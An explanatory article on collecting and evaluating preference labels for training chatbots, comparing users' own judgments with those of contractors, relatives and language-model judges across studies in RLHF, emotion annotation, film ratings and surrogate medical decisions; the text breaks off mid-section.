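# Collecting preference labels from the people they describe, and measuring the quality of those labels

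## What does a preference label record, and whose preference is it?

Companies that build AI chatbots train and test them partly on records of which answers people prefer. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, and it produces two answers. One lists the pros and cons, and the other suggests talking the move over with family first. The person who picks the better answer may be the user, who already talked to family last week, or a contractor who has never met the user and sees only the question and the two answers. Either way, the company adds the same row to its dataset, consisting of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

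Such a row is a preference label, a recorded judgment that a person prefers one response to another. (A rating of a single response also counts.) The answers to choose from are the candidate responses, and the represented person is the one whose preferences the label should capture, here the user. A label is first-party if the user chooses and third-party if a contractor or another AI model chooses on the user's behalf. The type therefore depends on both who chose and whose preferences the label is meant to capture. A contractor's choice is first-party information about the contractor's own taste, but it becomes a third-party label when the company uses it as information about the user.

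### From choices to scores

Developers usually feed preference labels into a reward model, a model trained to predict which response people will prefer. It takes in a question $q$ and an answer, and returns a single number, the reward $r$. The usual link between those numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which recent work such as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) still takes as its starting point:

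$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(r(q,a) - r(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. During training, the developer adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The penalty for each label is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two.

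In 2022 OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each question. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

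The basic formula has no term for who chose. If seven labels out of ten favour $a$, the best-fitting gap is $\log(7/3)$, about 0.85, whether all ten people lean mildly towards $a$ or seven always want $a$ and three always want $b$. In the second case, the reward model ranks the two options wrongly for those three people every time. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor to save money, so it would hardly have been possible to tell these cases apart from the data. A developer can add information about the person to the model's input, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* does with users' stored memories, but then it matters much more whether the labels describe that person.

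### Who asked, and who judged

A label can fail to reflect the preferences of the person it is meant to represent if someone else writes the question or judges the answers.

InstructGPT had mostly the second problem. OpenAI's customers wrote about 26,600 of the roughly 33,000 questions in its reward model's training set, and contractors wrote the rest, but contractors judged the answers to all of them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeller who reads only the question may misunderstand what the user meant. They instructed labellers to infer the user's intention, but the guiding question for borderline cases in the final evaluations was "which output would you rather receive", which is about the labeller's own taste. The intent was marked as unclear in about 8% of test questions, a figure that leaves out any misreadings nobody noticed.

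OpenAI also found that contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. In a related test, reward models predicted the choices of an unseen group of labellers 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers in the training set. These results are decent evidence that different groups of contractors have similar preferences. Neither test included customers' judgments, so they don't show whether contractors' preferences resemble those of customers.

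For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, researchers recruited 87 question owners, meaning people who had asked a question for their own reasons. Participants drew questions from their own ChatGPT histories and chose the answer they would prefer to receive. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) also collects preferences from question owners, but uses them to compare models. Users submit their own queries and vote between two models' answers, and each user gets a ranking of models computed only from their own votes.

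In a survey, the developer writes the question and people answer for themselves, which is the reverse of InstructGPT's arrangement. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, compared their views with its Model Spec (its written rules for model behaviour), and adopted some changes where the two differed. OpenAI's CoVal dataset similarly pairs artificial questions about contested values with participants' own accounts of what a model should do and avoid.

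In the remaining arrangement, the person represented neither asks the questions nor judges the answers. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests personalisation using 200 written personas, expanded from the profiles of 20 real people. A language model wrote some of the questions, and the researchers took others from an existing collection of chatbot queries and matched them to personas. Nine hired evaluators then read each persona, simulated that user, and picked the best answer; the majority choice counted as correct. This produced 8,298 test cases.

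| | The represented person judges | Someone else judges |
|---|---|---|
| **The represented person wrote the question** | Users compare answers to their own queries: *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, *Personalized Benchmarking* | Contractors judge answers to customers' questions: most of InstructGPT's data |
| **Someone else wrote the question** | The public answers a developer's questions: OpenAI's survey, OpenAI's CoVal | Evaluators judge on behalf of written personas: Tao and colleagues; also InstructGPT's contractor-written questions |

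PersonaFeedback is the extreme case because no real user exists who could correct the evaluators. PersonaFeedback also dropped pairs of answers on which its nine evaluators agreed too little. This makes the test cleaner, but it removes the cases where sensible people imagined the same user differently, which may well be the cases where one would most want to ask the user.

PersonaFeedback also told its evaluators to favour answers that drew suitably on several parts of the persona, which assumes that users prefer such answers. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had no such instruction. When the model had an ordinary prompt to use personal memories where relevant, they preferred the answer written with their memories 38.7% of the time and the one written without them 41.9% of the time; the rest were ties. The two studies used different answers and different people, so this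 doesn't show that PersonaFeedback's labels are wrong. It does show that users don't always prefer the answer that draws on what is known about them.

### Three accounts of what annotators do

Whether third-party judgment is a defect depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of that role and argues that each calls for its own way of choosing annotators and checking their work.

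On the first account, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT. Before hiring annotators, OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of examples and compared candidates' labels with their own. They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both flagging sensitive content and comparing answers, and an average score of 6 out of 7 for sample answers the candidates wrote. Ouyang and colleagues stated explicitly that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences as researchers. For an earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers similarly gave a labelling company instructions and about 100 of their own example comparisons.

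Under extension, labels are good if they agree with the designers' answer key, so a labeller who departs from it is wrong, more or less by definition. This becomes a problem when someone reads the same labels as a record of what users want, because screening for agreement with researchers tends to remove the labellers who might have shown where users and researchers differ.

The second account treats annotations as evidence, and Coyne distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks. If the question is factual, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, annotators need expertise. Agreement among them is then a sensible check, because independent experts who agree are probably right. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive, the annotators should represent that community. A 60-40 split between them may then be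 the finding itself, so discarding the 40% would damage the data.

On the third account, annotators have authority. Their choice gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not it matches some independent standard. Coyne has in mind something like a small legislature, a random or representative group whose decisions the developer agrees to respect. The appropriate test is how the developer chose the group and whether it overruled the group's decisions, not whether the members agreed with the designers or with each other. OpenAI's public survey leans toward this account, but if the company had the final say on which disagreements to act on, the survey was closer to evidence about public opinion.

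Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority, which seems right when the annotator is a contractor. But a user choosing between answers to their own question can be wrong about whether an answer is true, and still neither a researcher's answer key nor a majority of strangers can overrule them about which answer they prefer. Researchers still have to check whether the user read both answers, understood the task, answered sincerely, and would make the same choice again.

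The wording of a task can change what its labels record and how much annotators agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group, asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful, agreed 74% of the time, or 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second applied detailed guidelines and reached 94%, or 0.78. The third got a short definition of hate speech without the guidelines and agreed no more than the first (73%, or 0.15), so the guidelines produced the agreement. For a company enforcing a content policy, 0.78 is a good sign that its annotators apply the rules consistently. But it is very little help in learning which posts readers find hateful, and the first group's 0.20 doesn't indicate bad work, since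 they were asked for their own opinions.

Coyne places a chatbot's style under the extension account, arguing that developers have a right to decide how their product talks. They may have that right, but it doesn't make their guesses about users' tastes accurate. A company that reports "users prefer the warmer version" needs labels from users to support that claim.

### When first-party labels are unnecessary

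The person who asked a factual question is often a poor judge of whether the answer is correct, because they asked it without knowing the answer. A pharmacist, for example, should judge an answer about a drug dose. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) put such cases at the least subjective end of a scale, along with content anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement there means someone made a mistake. In the middle are patterns that guidelines can mostly define, though reasonable people will differ on some items. At the most subjective end are judgments that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a text is sexist. Kraus and Kroll want researchers to keep and analyse disagreement about these judgments.

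A researcher can learn how the public reacts to a text from a representative sample, without needing any particular person's label. It doesn't matter who wrote the text. Each participant reports their own reaction, and together the labels describe the population.

Many real questions call for both expert labels and the user's own. For example, a patient asks about a medicine, and one answer is more accurate while the other is easier to follow. Experts are suited to judging accuracy, and the patient to judging how easy each answer is to follow. A single "which is better?" click combines these judgments, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions like these, each with its own annotators and checks, at some extra cost.

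### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help distinguish these tests. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure.

First-party labels are not always reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The sample is small, but the result suggests that a single label may not record a person's settled view.

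High reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by violence. Its researchers wrote definitions that coders could apply consistently, and the coders did so. But the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

Even when researchers ask the right people, the labels may not record the preference they are meant to measure. In Kraus and Kroll's case study, a company had to choose between two filters for blocking unsuitable questions to a chatbot. The researchers took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked and surveyed 80 people chosen to resemble the product's users. Participants thought most of the questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and the researchers concluded that the stricter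 filter better matched users' preferences. But they had asked participants what kind of answer each question needed, not whether the chatbot should refuse to give one. A person could easily think a question calls for a subjective answer and still want the chatbot to answer it.

Researchers can test the validity of third-party labels directly by having the represented person judge the same candidate responses and counting how often the two choices match. Agreement among the third parties can't replace this test, because they may all share the same wrong picture of the person.

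## How accurately can other people judge what someone prefers or feels?

Emotion researchers can compare first-party and third-party labels fairly easily, because they can ask the person who wrote a message what it expressed and then ask strangers to judge the same message. Other researchers have run similar tests on film tastes and medical choices, which are closer to the preferences chatbot developers want to capture.

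### Emotions in social media posts

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 US social media users, who uploaded 729 of their own posts from the past year. For each post, the author ticked every emotion they believed it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six strangers then tried to identify the emotions the author had expressed. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of those traits. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts. The researchers combined the labels within each group by majority vote.

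Strangers' and models' labels agreed poorly with the authors' own. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Agreement was relatively high for anger, love and sadness, and lowest for realization, relief and approval.

Li and colleagues also calculated F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of the annotator's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the annotator found:

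$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an author ticks love, excitement and optimism, and a stranger ticks love and joy. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. The figures below are averages across emotions. The last column shows F1 after the researchers merged the 28 categories into seven broad groups, such as joy, anger and fear.

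| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Strangers different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The last column merges near-synonyms such as joy and excitement, so that confusing them doesn't count as an error. This raises the scores a good deal, but they stay far from 1, which means strangers must also have picked emotions quite unlike the ones the author reported.

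The language models beat both groups of people because they found more of the authors' emotions, though they were no more precise than the similar strangers. Part of their lead may come from the majority vote, which discards most of what three strangers notice when each notices something different. The models' labels agreed with each other more, so fewer were lost. Individual strangers had an average recall of 0.39 if they resembled the author and 0.35 if they didn't. Both figures are higher than their groups' recall, but the researchers averaged them differently, so the comparison is rough.

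Demographic similarity between annotators and authors raised F1 slightly, by 0.04 for the group votes and 0.02 for individual annotators. Li and colleagues also gave the models each author's age group, gender and race. This produced a statistically significant change in F1, but the median stayed at 0.40. They didn't have enough posts from each subgroup to work out which trait mattered. A developer that hires annotators similar to its users can expect slightly better labels, but nothing close to the quality of labels from the users themselves.

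### Customer-service chats and recorded speech

Outsiders can agree with each other and still be wrong about the person. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 participants played customers in written chats with what they believed was a customer-service bot, but a student worker was typing the replies. Each participant then labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same conversations. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa), was 0.61 among the outsiders but averaged only 0.21 between an outsider and the participant.

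The outsiders agreed with each other almost perfectly about which messages expressed gratitude (0.96), but they often disagreed with the participants. Of the messages that either the participant or an outsider marked as grateful, both marked only 28%, and only the outsider marked 56%. The outsiders were probably all responding to the words "thank you", which people also type to end a chat politely. For fear, relief and admiration, by contrast, only the participant reported the emotion in more than 70% of cases.

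Some of this gap may come from the study's design. The outsiders were the paper's main author and two trained students who had previously played the bot, while the participants had no training in the labels. Outsiders used the label "desire" but participants mostly didn't, perhaps because a customer who wants a refund doesn't think of that as an emotion.

How excited people sound to others can be almost unrelated to how excited they say they feel. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on listeners' ratings of speech and tested them against speakers' ratings of themselves. The ratings covered activation, which runs from calm to excited, and valence, which runs from negative to positive. On MuSE, a collection of unscripted monologues, the models' agreement with speakers was close to 0 for activation and about 0.3 for valence, where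 1 would mean identical ratings. One audio model scored 0.48 at predicting listeners' activation ratings but 0.03 against the speakers' own. Human listeners' agreement with speakers was no better, at −0.04 for activation and 0.30 for valence.

Valence was much easier to predict when the content mattered to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each sample's personal significance from 1 to 5. In the top group, agreement on valence reached 0.8 for MuSE and 0.7 for IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. In the lowest two groups it was near 0 and about 0.25. The same language model produced both the significance scores and these predictions, so a high score may partly reflect how easy the sample was for this model to interpret. Two other models did about as well on the most significant MuSE samples, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

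### Satisfaction and film tastes

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) compared users' satisfaction ratings for search conversations about their own questions with ratings from three outsiders, who tried to put themselves in the user's place. When the outsiders split two to one on whether a conversation was satisfactory, the user agreed with the one in the minority 36% of the time. The outsiders later discussed the conversations they disagreed on, which brought their agreement on overall ratings to a kappa of 0.96. The users took no part in those discussions, so the high agreement doesn't show that the outsiders had judged the users' satisfaction correctly.

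In *Standing in Your Shoes*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can predict someone else's film preferences. Sixteen users each rated 15 films they had watched and wrote a sentence about each one. They then read about other films, suggested by six recommendation methods (one of them random), and rated those from 1 to 5. Nineteen assessors used the earlier ratings and comments to predict the new ratings, with three assessors for each of 284 user-film pairs.

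The assessors predicted the exact rating 32.9% of the time and came within one point 77.8% of the time. Always guessing 3 would have come within one point 76.2% of the time, because users gave that share of the films a 2, 3 or 4. The assessors beat guessing by more when predicting whether the user liked the film (a rating of 4 or 5). They were right 62.1% of the time, while always guessing "liked it" would have been right about 50% of the time. So they learned something about the users' tastes from 15 ratings, but not much. They tended to overestimate how much users would like films, and they found dislikes harder to predict than likes.

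Taking a majority vote of three assessors raised agreement with the user only from 62.1% to 64.4%. If their mistakes had been independent, voting should have helped more, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. They also agreed with one another more often (67.8%) than with the user.

The assessors' predictions were much better for comparing the recommendation methods. Lu and colleagues ranked the methods once using the users' own ratings and once using the assessors' predictions. The similarity of the two rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was between 0.65 and 0.90 depending on the test. For a conventional evaluation based on films the users had already watched, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. Assessors can misjudge individual users and still rank the methods well, because many of their errors cancel out in an average over all users. The errors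 don't cancel if they favour one method. For example, assessors who consistently overrated popular films would inflate the score of a method that recommends popular films.

### Relatives and medical choices

When a patient can't make a decision, doctors commonly ask a family member, or someone the patient named in advance, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how well these surrogates do. In each study, patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, across 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen themselves did no better than the legal next of kin.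 A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), found a median accuracy of 71%, with half of its results between 64% and 75%.

The same three researchers then asked whether surrogates' knowledge of the patient was doing any work. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), they used surveys of the American public to write a simple rule. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise doesn't. The rule uses no information about the individual patient. In scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68% probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.)

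Agreement can also be high just because nearly everyone wants the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates in 96% of 200 pairs correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates said they would, so about 95% of pairs would have matched by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18.

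| Task | Other people were right | Rule that ignores the individual | Rule was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film rating, within one point (Lu and colleagues) | 77.8% | Always guess 3 | 76.2% |
| Film liked or not (Lu and colleagues) | 62.1% | Always guess "liked" | 50.3% |
| Life-saving treatment (Shalowitz and colleagues) | 78.4% | Follow the general public's preferences | 78.5% |
| Clot-dissolving drug (the stroke study) | 96% | Always guess "yes" | 97.5% |

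Relatives may know things about patients that the table doesn't show, because two predictors can be equally accurate but wrong about different people. The public-opinion rule is necessarily wrong about every patient whose wishes are unusual for the situation, while a daughter who knows that her father would want treatment even in a permanent coma gets that case right. The surrogates' average could include many such successes, offset by failures on ordinary patients. But a developer who sees that contractors matched users 75% of the time should still ask how often a rule that ignores the individual user would have matched them.

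### Why other people get it wrong

Often the outsider lacks information. One author in Li and colleagues' study posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism. A reader might guess the first two, but nothing in the text suggests optimism. Many of the posts on which annotators' labels least matched the author's came from Reddit discussions, where the annotators couldn't see the surrounding conversation.

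Evidence is mixed on whether relatives judge a patient's wishes more accurately after hearing the patient discuss them. The 2006 review found that earlier conversations about treatment didn't make surrogates more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older adults' knowledge of their partners' wishes, suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study that linked earlier discussion to higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher. The content of the conversation probably matters, since a relative who has heard "I wouldn't want to be a burden" still has little basis for deciding whether to approve antibiotics for pneumonia.

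In other cases the two people understand each other but use the labels differently. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) studied labels for sentences from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and for two existing emotion datasets. They found that emotion categories overlap systematically, and that annotators differ in how broadly they apply labels and where they draw the boundaries. The same problem affects rating scales. When all three of Chu and colleagues' outsiders gave a conversation the same score, the user gave that score too in 62% of cases. The figure was 91% after the researchers merged "satisfied" with "highly satisfied". Merging categories makes chance matches more likely, but a good part of the original disagreement was evidently about where "satisfied" ends. Vague questions can also lead to disagreement. Some of the medical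 scenarios described recovery only as "unlikely", which a patient might take to mean one chance in five and a spouse one in a thousand. Clearer definitions can reduce these errors without anyone learning more about the person.

Outsiders may also project their own tastes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Differences in the partners' attitudes to risk may have explained some of the errors. To tell projection apart from ignorance, researchers can ask outsiders what they would choose for themselves. Wrong predictions should lean towards those choices if the outsiders are projecting, or towards whatever they think most people want if they merely lack information.

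A related mistake is to judge what would be good for someone rather than what they would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which predictions improved when researchers specifically told family members to decide as the patient would. Instructions to annotators can make these mistakes more or less likely. InstructGPT's labellers were asked which answer they would rather receive, which makes it easy to project their own preferences onto users. By contrast, *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) had six annotators compare answers to coding questions on behalf of a described user, and told them to judge which answer served that user better, not which was correct.

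### Can people be wrong about themselves?

All of these comparisons treat the person's own label as the standard, but that label can also be wrong, because authors click carelessly, misread definitions and forget what they felt. To look for such errors, Li and colleagues had two researchers check every post for labels that its content couldn't reasonably justify. The researchers flagged 9.2%, most of them on posts where outsiders and authors disagreed strongly.

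The flagged posts are too few to explain the results. Even if the similar strangers had scored zero on all of them, dropping those posts would raise an average F1 of 0.32 to only about 0.35. Dropping them would also be circular, because the check relied on outsiders' reading of the post, which is what the study was testing. An author who labels a cheerful-looking post "sadness" may be reporting something true that readers can't see. Li and colleagues kept the flagged labels for this reason.

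The timing of a self-report matters too. MuSE's speakers rated themselves immediately after each monologue, and listeners' ratings hardly matched theirs. IEMOCAP's speakers rated themselves after watching recordings of their own performances, and listeners' agreement with those ratings was 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing probably explains the difference, though IEMOCAP's speakers were also acting, and people who act out an emotion tend to make it visible. Someone who watches a recording of themselves has the same evidence as a stranger. Their second rating may correct a hasty first one, or it may record how they looked instead of how they felt. So a self-report that agrees better with outsiders isn't necessarily more accurate.

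People sometimes have to predict their own preferences too. A healthy patient who says what they would want in a coma can't know how they would feel about it, and nobody can check the answer later. A user who rates a film from its plot summary is also predicting. People also didn't always repeat their own choices in the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so even a perfect judge wouldn't match every label.

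These are good reasons to check self-reports for carelessness and to collect them soon after the experience they describe, but they don't make a stranger's guess a better standard. To correct the author of a post, a stranger would need better evidence about the author's feelings than the author has, and most of the strangers in these studies saw only a single screenshot.

### From emotions to preferences between answers

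The emotion scores are weak evidence of how often a contractor will pick the answer a user prefers. Li and colleagues' annotators could choose any combination of 27 emotions, whereas a contractor comparing two answers would match the user about half the time by flipping a coin. The contractor can also see everything the user is choosing between, while an annotator can't see an author's emotion unless the author reveals it. If one answer contains code that doesn't run, nearly everyone will prefer the other, so the contractor can pick it without any insight into the user.

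Outsiders' tendency to rely on the same visible cues seems more likely to carry over. In the customer-service chats, outsiders agreed almost perfectly that "thank you" showed gratitude, though participants often hadn't reported feeling any. A warm tone or a mention of the user's hobbies could plausibly mislead contractors in the same way, since they can all see it and imagine a user who would like it.

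The film and medical studies are better guides because they involve actual preferences. They suggest that outsiders can judge fairly well what people in general want, but are less able to judge how a particular person differs. If that holds for chatbot answers, contractors' labels should work well for questions on which most users want the same thing, and for comparing whole systems across many users. They should work worst when users want different things. For example, one person deciding whether to take a job in another city might want a list of pros and cons, while another might want a suggestion to talk to their family.

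## Can a language model stand in for the person?

Asking users is slow and expensive, so developers often replace them with a language model, either as a simulated user or as an automatic judge. A simulated user is a model prompted to play the person by asking questions, responding to the replies, and sometimes rating the conversation afterwards. An automatic judge reads finished answers and picks the one the person would like. For the user deciding whether to take a job in another city, a simulated user would type the question and perhaps mention the family when the chatbot asked. An automatic judge would get a description of the user and choose between the list of pros and cons and the suggestion to talk to family.

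Researchers can test an automatic judge as they would a contractor, by counting how often it picks the answer the person picked. Simulated users are harder to test because a real person could say many different things next. Researchers usually compare whole conversations, for example by checking whether a chatbot succeeds as often with people as with simulated users.

### Judging from a profile

In an early test, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave language models profiles of real people and asked which of two responses each person would choose. Guessing would have been right half the time. GPT-4, the best model on average, was right 73% of the time for PRISM, a collection of feedback on chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. It managed 64% on opinion-survey questions and 59% on reactions to upsetting news articles. It also scored 95%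 on a set of Reddit posts, but there the profile practically contained the answer. (Someone who enjoys the outdoors probably wrote "I love hiking".)

Dong and colleagues blamed the low scores mainly on profiles that contained too little information. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't tell you much about what they like to drink. They therefore asked the models to rate their confidence in each prediction from 1 to 100, and counted ratings above 80 as confident. On the survey questions, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when confident and 60% otherwise. When the researchers cut the profile to location, education and ethnicity, the number of confident predictions fell by half, so GPT-4's ratings did partly reflect how much information it had. The weaker GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on these questions when it was confident.

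However, GPT-4 was confident about only 16% of the survey questions and 12% of the PRISM choices. A developer who keeps only confident predictions has no label for most of the data. The remaining labels probably also overrepresent questions on which people with similar profiles mostly agree, where asking the individual matters least.

Dong and colleagues also gave 300 of the survey questions to crowd workers, who read the same profiles. A majority vote of three workers matched the person's own answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. On confident predictions, GPT-4 matched 79.2% of the time and the workers 71.4%, but these figures come from only 48 and 42 questions, so the difference could easily be chance. By 2024, a model could guess a person's opinions from a profile about as well as strangers could, which made it a cheap replacement for third-party labels but not for the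 person's own.

### MyScholarQA, with synthetic and real users

A system can do well with synthetic users and automatic judges and still have faults that real users notice. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) used both synthetic and real users to test MyScholarQA, a tool that writes reports on scientific literature. The tool infers a researcher's profile from papers they select. When the researcher asks a question, it suggests actions, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes a report using the ones the researcher approves.

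For the synthetic test, Balepur and colleagues took questions from an existing benchmark and paired each with the papers of a published author who had not asked the question and took no part in the study. They scored the results on 16 metrics, many of which relied on an automatic judge. About 97% of the statements in the tool's profiles were consistent with the papers they cited, and its reports beat those of the non-personalised system it was built on, on all five measures. When shown a profile, the judge preferred the personalised actions to generic ones more than 90% of the time.

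The judge had also passed a check against a human. One of the researchers rated a sample of outputs without seeing its verdicts, and on the yes-or-no metrics the two agreed between 82% and 97% of the time. But the researcher was a third party too. In a pilot study, five people who used such tools liked about 60% of the suggested actions, whether personalised or generic. That is a tiny sample and an early version of the tool, but it's a long way from the judge's near-unanimous preference. (All five did prefer the personalised reports.)

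Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own, used the tool while thinking aloud, and rated what it produced. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, actions and parts of reports. One author read all 1,044 judgments and sorted the complaints by type. The table lists the nine most common.

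| Part of the tool | What participants objected to | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that didn't fit their field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A general claim that was true of only some of their papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit of the whole field presented as their own | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("you are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
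| Actions | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of an approved action ignored | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues conclude that their metrics missed all nine. That seems slightly too strong, since one metric measured whether reports followed the approved actions and another whether actions conflicted with the question. There, the judge may have checked for roughly the right thing but applied a lower standard than the users did. Other complaints would be very hard to detect without asking the users. For example, some participants rejected profile statements that were true of their papers because the statements described something they didn't care about.

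The researchers tested whether language models could predict these complaints when told what to look for. They matched each output a participant disliked with two that the same participant liked. They gave four models the material the participant had seen, a definition of the error and six worked examples, and asked whether the participant would be satisfied. Always answering "yes" would have been right two-thirds of the time, and no model did significantly better than that for any type of error. Giving the models fewer examples, or a simpler question without the definition, didn't help.

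This test could have detected only a fairly large advantage. The researchers included error types with as few as about 50 examples, and with 50 examples a judge would have to be right about 80% of the time for its lead to be unlikely to be due to chance. So the judges may have had some weak ability to predict complaints, but they were nowhere near good enough to replace the interviews.

Few researchers run such interviews. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. Only two included studies with real users. One had eight participants, and the other collected satisfaction ratings from 1,233.

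### Real conversations, judged by strangers

Unlike its interviews, MyScholarQA's synthetic test used artificial users and artificial judges. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and had people judge the results. However, the judges were three paid annotators reading other people's conversations, so none of the labels are first-party. The study can therefore show where models and strangers disagree, but not which of them is closer to the user's own judgment.

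The paper divides personalisation into three stages. In the first, a model reads someone's past conversations and lists lasting facts about them. The share of facts that annotators found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Over half of the problems were overgeneralisations, such as concluding that a user "is learning French" from one request for a translation. In other cases the model mistook the content of a task for information about the user, such as five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. Synthetic conversations contain less material that could mislead the model in these ways, probably because they are written to reveal a list of traits chosen beforehand.

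Zhang and colleagues corrected many of these mistakes by training a small classifier on the annotators' labels and sending the facts it flagged back to the original model for revision. In a trial with 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

The second stage is deciding which facts should affect the answer to a new question. The questions came from another dataset, so the users hadn't asked them. Annotators considered about 20% of the facts relevant, and the models 40% to 60%. Before extra training, one small model concluded that a user's creativity should affect the answer to a basic question about modes and scales in music theory. The five models agreed with each other more (an average kappa of 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30. A developer who checked one model's choices against another's would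 therefore have been falsely reassured, because the models shared a tendency to judge too many facts relevant.

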